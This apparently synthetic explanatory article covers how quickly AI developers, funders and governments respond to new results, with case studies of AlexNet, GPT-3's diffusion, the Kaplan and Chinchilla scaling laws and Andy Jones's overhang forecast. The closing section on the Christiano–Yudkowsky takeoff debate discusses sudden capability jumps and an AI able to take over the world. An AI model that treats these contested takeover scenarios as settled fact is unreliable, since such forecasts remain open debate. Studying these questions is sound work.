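# How fast the AI field responds to new capability and safety results, and what slow response means for risk

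## What counts as a response, and how its speed is measured

When researchers show that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do something new, or that it fails in a dangerous way, rival developers may try to match the new ability or change how they train and test their own systems. Investors and grant-makers may move money, and governments may write rules. The response time is the interval between a result becoming available and one of these actors changing what it builds, funds or requires. It can be short. About six months after an image-recognition contest in 2012, Google had bought the winning team's company. But the winners' basic method dated from the 1950s, and most of the field had long neglected it.

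A slow response can reduce risk or increase it. If competitors take longer to reproduce a dangerous capability, everyone else has more time to prepare for its spread. But a laboratory's systems keep running without a new safeguard until the laboratory adopts it, and a warning helps only to the extent that people can act on it before the harm occurs.

### From result to practice

The path from a result to a response has six steps. Researchers obtain the result and publish it. Other people notice it, believe it, commit money and staff to a response, and change their practice. Delays can occur at any step, and the steps do not always come in that order.

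Delay before publication is the hardest kind for outsiders to see. On 24 August 2022 OpenAI showed its language model GPT-4 to Bill Gates and a group of Microsoft executives at Gates's home (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023, *Ego, fear and money*). The public first saw GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI's competitors therefore had nothing to respond to for more than six months, while Microsoft was adding the technology to its Bing search engine by October. The same result had two response times, one for those who saw it privately and one for everyone else.

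The episode also shows that noticing a technology is different from believing it works. Five months before the demonstration, Gates had told OpenAI's leaders that he doubted large language models (programs that learn from text to produce text) could work. He would stay sceptical until one did a task that required critical thinking, such as passing an Advanced Placement biology test. In August GPT-4 got one of 60 questions wrong on an advanced biology test.

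Noticing a result also takes time, and how much depends partly on how the result is presented. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed research on time lags in medicine. One of the studies it covered found that a paper introducing a new statistical technique needed four to six years to collect 25 citations, while an article explaining a technique could collect 500 in the same period.

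Uptake means that an actor adopts a finding in its own practice. Even a well-cited finding may have no uptake, and a laboratory can discuss a safety paper for years without changing any of its tests. Diffusion, by contrast, is the spread of models, code, data and ideas from whoever had them first. An open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, may diffuse widely within a day of release, but months may pass before anyone builds on it.

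### Measures of speed

Nobody can observe all six steps at once, so researchers measure response time by picking two events and counting the days between them. Five pairs of events are useful for AI.

| Measure | The clock starts when | The clock stops when | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to replication | a group publishes a result | another group reproduces it | private or failed attempts; whether anyone goes on to use the result |
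| Matching lag | one developer reaches a capability level | another developer reaches the same level | whether the second was responding or already on its way; unreleased models |
| Safety paper to laboratory practice | researchers publish a danger or a remedy | a laboratory changes its training, testing or release | unpublished practice; adoption in name only |
| Revision of forecasts | a surprising result appears | forecasters change their estimates | changes of mind between surveys; whether belief leads to action |
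| Event to law | an incident or a release takes place | a statute takes effect | earlier voluntary changes; weak enforcement |

Matching lag is the easiest measure to misread. Developing a large model usually takes months, so a rival that catches up in eight weeks very probably started before the result was public. In that case, the lag measures how close the two developers already were.

All five measures also fail to capture responses that never happen. The review by Morris and colleagues cites a study that followed research projects at an Australian hospital from ethical approval to first publication. The range ended at 5.7 years for projects with positive results and at infinity for those with negative or inconclusive results. An average over completed cases leaves out projects that are never published, which makes a field look faster than it is.

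### Two scales of capability

Measuring a matching lag requires a scale on which to place both developers, and two are in common use. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number per model. A model gets a higher number by doing better on harder benchmarks. The units are arbitrary and are set by fixing the scores of two models. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of AI evaluation in academic papers, gives these as 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5.

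Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. They assume that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α<sub>b</sub>(C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α a number for how steeply scores rise on that benchmark, and σ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, a computer can fit all the capabilities and difficulties together; the paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models.

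The fit converts a capability gap into a time gap. On the paper's scale, the frontier, meaning the most capable models at each date, rose by about 0.55 units a year, and the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other. Dividing that spread by the yearly rise gives a little over four months. The weakness of this method is that it scores each model with a single number, which Ho and colleagues concede cannot fully capture a model's abilities. They found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Two developers can therefore tie on the ECI while one is well ahead in a particular dangerous skill.

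The other scale is the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR introduced. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines it as the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes with 50 per cent success. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, ran the models on the same tasks, and found a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The frontier horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

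*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) states that the time horizon is not how long an agent can work unattended, though people often read it that way. A 50 per cent success rate is also a low bar for real work, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that a model's horizon is much shorter at 80 per cent. The same paper notes that a computer could score every task, which favours the kind of work on which AI training goes best. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique, treats the full curve of success against task length as a more complete summary than the 50 per cent point alone. The scale also has a ceiling. *The Customer Is the Builder* follows its source's fitting rule and excludes from its trend every model with a 50 per cent horizon above 16 hours. Still, the time horizon broadly agrees with the capability score,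 which accounts for about 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon in Ho and colleagues' data.

### A worked example: AlexNet

In the annual ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, teams wrote programs to name the objects in photographs. A program could give five labels for each picture, and it made an error if none of them was right. The organisers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), records the winning program's error rate as 28.2 per cent in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011. Both winners relied on visual features engineers had designed by hand.

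In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, entered the ImageNet image-recognition contest with a convolutional neural network, a layered program that learns its own visual features from raw pixels. The network, later called AlexNet, had 60 million adjustable parameters, and Krizhevsky trained it on a computer with two graphics cards. Its error was 16.4 per cent, or 15.3 per cent with extra training data. The runner-up, which used hand-designed features, had an error of 26.2 per cent, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so the hand-designed approach had made no progress in a year.

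Other researchers changed their methods by the next contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* reports that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks, and that almost all teams did in 2014, but it gives no exact counts. Some of that shift came from new teams rather than from earlier entrants changing their methods, since 24 teams took part in 2013, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined. The shift was also uneven. The 2013 winner in object detection, a related task in which programs must find every object in a picture, still used densely sampled colour features and used a convolutional network only to rescore the results.

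Companies moved faster than the researchers. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, offered Hinton and his students $12 million to join it. According to Metz and colleagues, Hinton responded by setting up an auction. Microsoft and the London start-up DeepMind bid and dropped out, Baidu stayed in until the end, and Google won at $44 million. The University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* (2013) announced the sale on 12 March, months before the next contest could show whether others could make the method work.

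Facebook created its own deep-learning group in September 2013 and recruited Yann LeCun of New York University to run it. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (MIT Technology Review, 2014) puts the price at more than $400 million, while Metz and colleagues put Google's offer at $650 million. The Montreal researcher Yoshua Bengio estimated at the time that the world had only about 50 experts in deep learning, a dozen of them at DeepMind, so a company that believed the result immediately could still have found nobody to hire.

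Before this, neural networks had been neglected for decades. The introduction to a published extract from *Genius Makers*, a book by the journalist Cade Metz, dates the concept to the 1950s and says the field had considered it a dead end. The Computer History Museum's *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public* claims that very few machine-learning researchers used neural networks before AlexNet and that almost all did afterwards. A museum announcement is weaker evidence than a survey, but the contest records support the claim for image recognition.

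Whether the field was slow depends on when we start counting. The delay is about sixty years if we count from the 1950s, but only about one year if we count from the contest. The shorter figure is a fairer measure of response, because neural networks had no comparable win in the contest before 2012, and part of the long wait was probably for hardware fast enough to train them. But it leaves out the effect of earlier doubts about the approach. While few people thought it worth trying, few were in a position to get the result that would have persuaded the rest.

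### Why responses are slow

Established researchers can hold a field to their own approach without meaning to. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 leading life scientists who died while still active. They compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists had lived. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7 per cent less in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. These outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. The effect built up slowly, and the outsiders' gain took five years to fully offset the collaborators' decline.

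The prospect of challenging the stars seems to have deterred outsiders, rather than the stars' control of grants or journals, though entry was also weaker where their collaborators had such control. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the result to sciences organised differently, such as particle physics with its very large teams. Frontier AI development, with its enormous capital needs, may be closer to that case. They also note that earlier studies found little evidence that established scientists are slower than novices to accept a true revolution, perhaps because ignoring one is too damaging. AlexNet fits that remark rather well. Resistance from established researchers probably matters more for findings that are important but less dramatic, as many safety findings are.

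Crowding also slows a field. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. They argue that overloaded readers fall back on work they already know, and that new ideas arriving too fast compete for attention. The ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers is much more stable from year to year in larger fields, with a rank correlation of 0.25 when a field publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 when it publishes 100,000.

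As a field grows, a new paper becomes less likely ever to join the most-cited 0.1 per cent, but the few that do get there quickly. For papers from 1980, Chu and Evans's model predicts a median of nine years in a small field and under one year in the largest. Artificial intelligence is among the ten biggest subjects in their data. If the pattern holds there, a handful of AI results will reach the whole field within months, while most, including some that deserve attention, never will. Citations are a poor proxy for uptake, and Chu and Evans cannot rule out other causes, although the effect of size persists when they account for the passage of time.

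Some slowness is good judgement. A promising result from a small experiment may fail at a larger scale, and the first reports of a finding are not a fair sample of the evidence. Among the medical studies that Morris and colleagues reviewed, one found that clinical trials with null or negative results took on average just over a year longer to appear than trials with positive ones, so the earliest papers skew positive. Another compared early abstracts on cancer drugs with the full publications and found that the results had changed in all three cases. Haste also has drawbacks. Doctors widely gave lidocaine to heart-attack patients as a preventive treatment for 25 years with no evidence that it worked. Meanwhile, clot-dissolving drugs, which did have evidence behind them, waited six years for a standard recommendation.

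### The seventeen years of medicine

The best-known estimate of the delay between research and practice, 17 years on average, also comes from medicine. The evidence for it is much weaker than its fame suggests. *How long does biomedical research take?* explains that three separate estimates arrived at 17 but covered different, though overlapping, parts of the process. One ran from original research to use in practice, and another from the discovery of a drug to its sale.

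Morris and colleagues found 23 papers that measured some kind of lag. Few were comparable, and only one used implementation as its end point. Its estimate of 17 years was the sum of figures from separate studies of separate phases. One of those figures was a range of 6 to 13 years, and allowing for that range raises the total to as much as 23 years. Averages also hide large differences between treatments. In newborn care, five advances took between 13 and 21 years to pass through four generations of research papers.

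The number therefore can't serve as a benchmark for AI, where the lag from paper to imitation and the lag from incident to statute have even less in common than the phases of drug development. The medical work is more useful for showing how delay reduces the benefits of research. One study of British research into heart disease assumed a lag of 17 years and estimated the yearly return from better health at 9 per cent. With a lag of 10 years the return rose to 13 per cent, and with 25 years it fell to 6 per cent. Lags can also change. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* examines how a vaccine might get from research to use in 17 months, and starts from the observation that an extreme crisis makes extraordinary things possible.

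## 2020 to 2022: how other laboratories responded to GPT-3

On 28 May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times larger than its predecessor. Several rivals already had the money and computers to build something similar. How long they took to respond depends on whether we count models they kept private, because the first company to surpass GPT-3 waited a year before publishing.

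### What GPT-3 showed

GPT-3 learned by predicting the next piece of a text and had 175 billion adjustable parameters. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced it, that was ten times as many as any earlier non-sparse model (one that uses all its parameters on every word). The previous version, GPT-2, worked in much the same way but had 1.5 billion parameters.

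GPT-3 could pick up a task from examples in its input, without any retraining. A user typed a few solved cases, such as unscrambled anagrams, then an unsolved one, and the model continued the pattern. With this method, called few-shot learning, GPT-3 sometimes did better than systems trained for one task on far more examples. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), it fell short on other tests, and GPT-2 had mostly lacked the ability. Average accuracy over 42 benchmarks rose with model size, and rose faster when the model was given several examples. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) records that people at a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and more text.

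The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that most researchers at first found the GPT-3 paper disappointing, because such a large increase in model size had brought only moderate gains in test scores. OpenAI had also written the paper to avoid attention and skipped its usual blog post.

Ben Cottier traced what happened next in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities study he did mostly in 2022. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 per cent of their eventual peak until 11 July, then peaked within two weeks. By then people with early access were posting examples of the model writing working software. The AI Index dates GPT-3's unveiling to July 2020, which is two months late but roughly when most people heard of it.

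### Why scaling was a minority view

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that larger neural networks, trained with more data and computation, keep gaining new abilities. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern (2020) argued for it and explained why he had long doubted it.

The argument starts from what a model must learn to predict text well. We can measure its error in bits per character, roughly the number of yes-or-no answers still needed to identify the next character. A model that guesses at random has an error of eight bits. Learning which letters are common reduces this to about five, learning to spell reduces it to three or four, and learning associations between words reduces it to about two. Further gains are tiny. For example, always matching "he" or "she" to the right person, rather than guessing, saves less than 0.02 bits per character.

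People manage about 0.7 bits. To close the remaining gap, a model would have to track which characters in a story have died, or know that ice cream in a freezer doesn't melt. So a model that keeps getting better at prediction must eventually learn something like reasoning.

Gwern objected that this argument shows only what a near-perfect predictor would be like, not that training would ever produce one. Training might require more text than exists, and models might not get past surface patterns or might need a different design to handle abstraction. He had taken the results of other large models of the time, including Google's T5 and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, as signs that the gains were tailing off. Many researchers also believed that human-like abilities needed complicated, specially designed systems, and much of their work depended on that belief.

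Cost was another reason for doubt. Gwern estimated that computing for GPT-3 cost about $5 million, an extraordinary amount for machine learning. A model 100 times larger might cost up to a hundredth as much as the Manhattan Project. Many researchers thought building one was absurd, but Gwern thought it would be cheap for what it might achieve.

### The scaling laws and their correction

OpenAI had evidence, beyond intuition, that scaling up would improve its models. In January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) showed that a model's prediction error, or loss, falls along a smooth curve as the model, its training data or the computing power used to train it grows. Some of these trends held across a more than ten-million-fold increase in scale.

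GPT-3 continued the trend. Gwern reproduces the curve that its developers fitted:

L = 2.57 × C<sup>−0.048</sup>

Here L is the loss and C is the training computation in petaflop/s-days, each a quadrillion calculations a second for one day. Ten times more computation cuts the loss by about 10 per cent. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times more computation would give 1.24. The formula cannot predict which abilities will appear at a given loss. Gwern knew of nobody who had made a numerical prediction that few-shot learning would emerge where it did.

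For a fixed computing budget, Kaplan and colleagues also recommended training very large models on a fairly modest amount of data and stopping well before the models had learned all they could. Developers followed this advice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts GPT-3 and DeepMind's later model Gopher at only one to two training tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter.

The advice was wrong, and a DeepMind team corrected it in March 2022, 26 months after the first paper. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, so a developer with a hundred times as much computing should train a model with ten times as many parameters on ten times as much data.

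They tested this by training a model called Chinchilla on the same computing budget as Gopher. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and, according to *EfficientLLM* (2025), trained on about 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, so its total computation was similar. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and two other large models across a wide range of tests, and it was cheaper to run.

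The field adopted OpenAI's rule quickly but took two years to find the flaw in it. Cottier estimates that following the corrected rule cuts the computing needed to match GPT-3 by about a factor of three. The error probably lasted partly because few groups could afford the hundreds of training runs needed to check the rule. The delay held capabilities back somewhat, but once the rule was corrected, developers could make this saving without new hardware.

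Researchers still disagree about the source of the mistake. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes it to extrapolation from the early stages of training, while *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes it to the use of small models and a count that left out some parameters. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate part of the correction, disputes the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues reported. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for a fixed training budget. Some developers now deliberately train small models on far more tokens than that, because small models cost less to use.

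### Jones's forecast

In July 2020, Andy Jones argued in the LessWrong post *Are we in an AI overhang?* that AI was in an overhang, meaning that people could already build a much more capable system but nobody had tried. He expected GPT-3 to trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies within months rather than years.

He first compared the cost of GPT-3 with the budgets of large technology companies. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million in computing and another $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital investment, which he rounded to $100 billion for the three together. Spending a hundred times as much as GPT-3 on computing would cost $500 million, and even a $1 billion project would take only 1 per cent of the three companies' annual spending.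 Waymo, the self-driving car company, was already raising $2 billion at a time.

Computing might also become cheaper. Jones based the estimate on Nvidia's V100 chip, which cost $10,000 and performed 30 trillion calculations a second. About 33 such chips supply one petaflop/s, and spreading their price over a year gives roughly $1,000 per petaflop/s-day. A consumer graphics card offered 125 trillion calculations a second for $1,000, or about $25 per petaflop/s-day. A project 100 times the size of GPT-3 would need 364,000 petaflop/s-days, which would cost $364 million at the first price and $9 million at the second. Jones treated the second price as a lower bound, since GPT-3 would have appeared much sooner if anyone could compute that cheaply.

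He then considered other obstacles. He was not worried about data, because the world's 130 million books alone held enough words for a model 1,000 times larger. Chips were a harder problem. GPT-3 had used the equivalent of 1 per cent of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, so a single project 100 times larger would use a full quarter's sales. Engineers would also have to connect hundreds of thousands of chips, where GPT-3 had needed about 500, and find a way for models to handle longer texts. He thought none of these three problems was likely to be solved within months. His argument that companies could afford such projects was therefore much stronger than his argument about when they would start them.

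Nine months later, a reader pointed out that nobody had announced anything close to 100 times GPT-3's compute. Jones agreed and called his post "shrill". GPT-3 had changed his mind enormously, and he had mistaken his unusual reaction for a typical one. He knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety, even among people he would have expected to respond as he did. Jones still thought companies could spend vastly more, but convincing the people who held the budgets had turned out to be much harder than he expected, and he was not unhappy about that difficulty.

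He had calculated what companies could do and assumed that they would soon want to do it. An overhang can last as long as potential funders remain unconvinced. This matters for the later debate about sudden jumps in capability.

### Gwern's explanation

One reader of Jones's post asked why Google or DeepMind had not already trained such a model in private. Google had competent researchers and had invented the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3.

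Gwern replied that they had no such thing, because they did not believe in the scaling hypothesis as OpenAI's leaders did. He thought Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, was too practical to spend heavily on speculative work that might never improve a product. He said DeepMind expected to reach general intelligence by reproducing the brain one module at a time. In his view, it would fund scaling up a design that had already worked on a hard problem, but it expected to need years of further invention and was in no hurry.

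OpenAI had fewer people than DeepMind and no rich parent company, so it couldn't win by DeepMind's method and had little to lose by trying a different one. Gwern argued that competitors could copy GPT-3 fairly easily if they wished, since the cost was still trivial for them, but that they lacked "the courage of their convictions". He doubted that GPT-3 would change many research philosophies, let alone start an arms race.

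On 26 October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper, Gwern noted in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that no other model had come near GPT-3. None had even passed the 17 billion parameters of Turing-NLG, an earlier Microsoft model.

There was some evidence against him at the time. Another reader of Jones's post observed that Google Brain had taken only half a year to build T5, a model eight times larger than GPT-2, so Google had evidently been willing to scale up in moderate steps. The evidence from October was also incomplete, because Gwern could count only the models that companies had announced.

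### Cottier's count

Cottier studied nine models in depth, including GPT-3. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it was a dense (non-sparse) network trained to predict text one piece after another, using at least 10<sup>23</sup> calculations in training. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Seven of the nine models qualified. The other two, PanGu-alpha from China and GPT-NeoX-20B from the independent research collective EleutherAI, were clearly worse than GPT-3. The number of calculations is only a proxy for ability, but the threshold is sensible here because a developer who followed Chinchilla's rule could match GPT-3 with about a third of its computing, which is almost exactly the cut-off.

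Cottier estimates that the first model better than GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher, came seven months later, in December 2020. The first deliberate replication of GPT-3 to be shared, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months and came in May 2022.

The second figure depends on a generous standard. Cottier counted a model as a replication if its developer trained it from scratch with the same design and it performed within 2 per cent of the original on the same benchmarks. OPT-175B only just passed, averaging about 2 per cent below GPT-3 on 14 benchmarks. In January 2023 Cottier added a note that OPT-175B was very probably much less capable overall. If so, an equal replication took longer than 23 months. The model was also not fully open, since researchers had to apply to Meta for the parameters. In mid-November 2022 Cottier was still 90 per cent confident that nobody had released a model that was clearly better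 than GPT-3 and immediately available for anyone to download.

However, replication is a poor measure of how far the ability to build a model like GPT-3 had spread. Besides Meta, only EleutherAI had openly tried to copy GPT-3, and it did not succeed. But Cottier found nine other models that met his definition and came out before OPT-175B. Their developers had made changes, such as making the model larger or training it mainly in another language. A company gains little prestige from repeating a rival's result exactly, so most of those able to do it preferred to try something new. The first of the nine to become public was HyperClova, from the South Korean company Naver, a year after GPT-3.

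### Money, skill and belief

Cottier found that developers faced different obstacles. For most, the main one was the cost of computing, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train very large models. His estimates for GPT-3 and its replication, with 90 per cent confidence intervals, show how large the barrier was and how quickly it fell.

| | GPT-3 (published May 2020) | OPT-175B (published May 2022) |
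|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including trial and error | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Much of the saving came from newer chips, which could be up to six times more efficient than those OpenAI had used. Published methods and free software also helped. He estimated that computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries in a typical project, with a range of 3 to 81. Collecting the raw text cost less than salaries.

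A team trying to build a model like GPT-3 could partly make up for a lack of skill with money, and the reverse. A team with a total computing budget of about $2 million could afford almost no mistakes, so it would have needed the talent and hardware of the top three to seven laboratories. With about $10 million, four people with two years of relevant experience between them might have succeeded. EleutherAI had neither budget. A cloud company, CoreWeave, gave it free computing in exchange for help testing new hardware, but the supply ran short, and EleutherAI's best model used about a sixth of GPT-3's computation. Cottier was 85 per cent confident that no university, very small company, independent group or state laboratory had publicly produced a model like GPT-3 alone in the two years after its release.

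Google and DeepMind faced neither obstacle, since they had the engineers, data and computers. Cottier thought they had not realised how useful such models would be, or how predictably the models would improve with scale, until they saw GPT-3. This agrees with Gwern's account, and Cottier supported it with interviews.

Interviewees gave differing accounts. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, said that colleagues there began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 then "did add an organizational push". Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models, thought GPT-3 was impressive as engineering but not surprising. She believed Google could have built a similar model earlier, but was unsure whether it would have made it a priority. Some people at both companies evidently already had the idea of scaling up language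 models, so the organisations seem to have lacked commitment more than insight.

Because of this difference, keeping the model's parameters private delayed smaller groups more than it delayed Google and DeepMind. Smaller groups could neither get GPT-3 itself nor afford to build another, so they had to wait. For Google and DeepMind, the most valuable information was that the method worked, and OpenAI had published that. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up its imitators, ahead of donated computing and free training software. The technical details mattered less. He estimates that publishing every training setting saves an imitator about 8 per cent of its computing costs.

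GPT-3's capabilities also spread slowly partly because the model was expensive to train. Much smaller companies soon produced systems comparable to DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. One of these, Stable Diffusion, needed about a sixth of GPT-3's computation and ran on chips roughly six times more efficient, which by Cottier's rough calculation made it 36 times cheaper to train. The 23-month lag for GPT-3 therefore shouldn't be treated as the normal time for a capability to reach people outside the leading laboratories. How long leading developers now take to match each other is a separate question.

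### What outsiders could not see

DeepMind trained Gopher, which would surpass GPT-3, for 920 hours in November and December 2020. The training run started within about five weeks of Gwern's late October note that nobody had come near GPT-3. DeepMind published nothing about Gopher until December 2021, so for a year, anyone who judged its response by published papers would have concluded that it had barely reacted.

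OpenAI had also held back its result. Cottier guesses that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, seven months before the paper came out. The response time between the same two models therefore differs greatly depending on whether one uses training dates or publication dates.

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 finishes training (October 2019, a guess) | Gopher finishes training (December 2020) | 14 months |
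| GPT-3 paper (May 2020) | Gopher finishes training (December 2020) | 7 months |
| GPT-3 paper (May 2020) | Gopher paper (December 2021) | 19 months |

The middle row is the best measure of how fast DeepMind responded to public news, although the company had already started work on large language models. Outsiders could observe only the last row. The first row shows how far apart the two companies actually were.

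Evaluating a model and writing a paper take time, so not all of the wait before publication was deliberate. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published four months sooner and DeepMind nine months sooner. Both laboratories seem to have delayed partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model, and he thinks both delays considerably slowed the spread of such models. A senior member of OpenAI described the wait as nerve-racking, because a rival might publish first.

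That fear may have been exaggerated. Cottier estimates that without the GPT-3 and scaling-law papers, it would have taken six months for anyone else to discover the scaling laws or build a model of similar ability (90 per cent interval: one to 18 months). If he is right, OpenAI could probably have waited longer without losing its place, and its rivals would have started later.

The six months come from a rougher estimate of how early GPT-3 was. Cottier took three guesses at when the field would have expected such a model and weighted them by how much he trusted each. The average trend in training computation pointed to 25 months after GPT-3's actual publication, the upper range of that trend to 2 months, and the opinion of one researcher to 12:

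0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

He then shortened this to six, because Turc had not found GPT-3 surprising and because interest in language models had been growing at the leading laboratories since about 2018. His best guess is that GPT-3 also sped up the work at Google and DeepMind by six months. These are one researcher's judgements after about 500 hours of work and conversations with some 30 experts, and he warns that many of his figures could be off by a large factor. No rival announced a comparable model within the next six months, as a company with one nearly finished might have done, which is some evidence that independent discovery would have been slow.

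Jones's forecast was wrong even counting Gopher. When he retracted it in the spring of 2021, Gopher had existed for about four months without his knowing. But Gopher took less than twice as much computation as GPT-3, and he had predicted a hundred times as much. DeepMind responded faster than outsiders could tell, because it kept Gopher secret, but its response was far smaller than the overhang argument implied.

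Gwern changed his assessment once the private work became public. In a 2022 comment on *Are we in an AI overhang?*, he wrote that DeepMind and Google Brain had both moved enormously towards scaling since May 2020. DeepMind had done so "fairly quickly", judging by when it seemed to have started Gopher, and Google Brain perhaps somewhat more slowly. Facebook's laboratory puzzled him because it kept buying hardware and publishing work that relied on scale, while its best-known scientist, Yann LeCun, continued to scoff at scaling.

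By then Gwern thought the larger constraint at Google and DeepMind was their apparent inability to ship products. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* he predicted that the biggest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. He later called this his most important wrong prediction, because the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT panicked them into doing so.

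## 2021 and 2025: the debate over whether slow response leads to sudden jumps

The largest AI laboratories could have afforded to build a model like GPT-3 well before they were interested in doing so. Some researchers expect this kind of neglect to lead to a sudden jump, in which a small group takes up an idea that others have ignored and builds a system far ahead of the field before anyone can respond. Others think that is unlikely once enough money is at stake. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated the question in 2021. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, revived it in 2025.

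The debate is about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Confusingly, people use the same labels for different takeoff speeds. According to AI Impacts, a research group, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output currently grows just under 3 per cent a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would require annual growth of 19 per cent. A takeoff that Christiano calls slow could therefore be over within a few years, and Bostrom would call it moderate.

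### The argument in four premises

The case for a jump caused by slow response runs as follows.

1. AI developers leave a promising line of research underfunded for years, although it could already produce results.
2. In the meantime, cheap improvements pile up. Chips get faster, and neighbouring fields develop tools and ideas that nobody has yet applied to it.
3. Whoever finally pursues the research collects these gains within months, instead of one at a time over years.
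4. The resulting system is so far ahead that competitors, governments and safety researchers have little time to react.

Christiano accepts the premise of neglect for minor problems but rejects it for any research close to transforming the economy. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mainly disputes the premise of rapid gains, because he thinks even a very different approach would take a long time to become powerful. The writer Scott Alexander accepts that laboratories ignore alternatives while their current methods work, but he expects the next method to continue the existing trend rather than exceed it. Yudkowsky thinks all four premises could hold for the most dangerous systems. Byrnes also expects rapid gains and little time to react, but because he thinks the crucial research is hard and will produce nothing impressive until shortly before superintelligence,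 not because it lacks funding.

Neglect alone does not cause a sudden jump in capabilities. After GPT-3, Andy Jones forecast that companies would start projects a hundred times larger. They could afford to, but none did so in the time he expected.

### Christiano's case for continuous progress

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. If many people want the thing and the worse version is almost as good, somebody will build the worse version first. So before anyone has an incredibly powerful AI, someone should have a very powerful one, which would already have large effects on economic growth and military strength.

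He also made the point in terms of money, in a passage that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discuss. Suppose somebody can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worth spending half as much on an AI that could merely transform the world, because its owner would have made enormous profits in those six months. This reasoning assumes that somebody notices the earlier opportunity and acts on it quickly.

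Human evolution looks like a counterexample. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), a summary of the debate, Alexander notes that neuron counts roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase changed little, while the second led to mathematics and spaceships.

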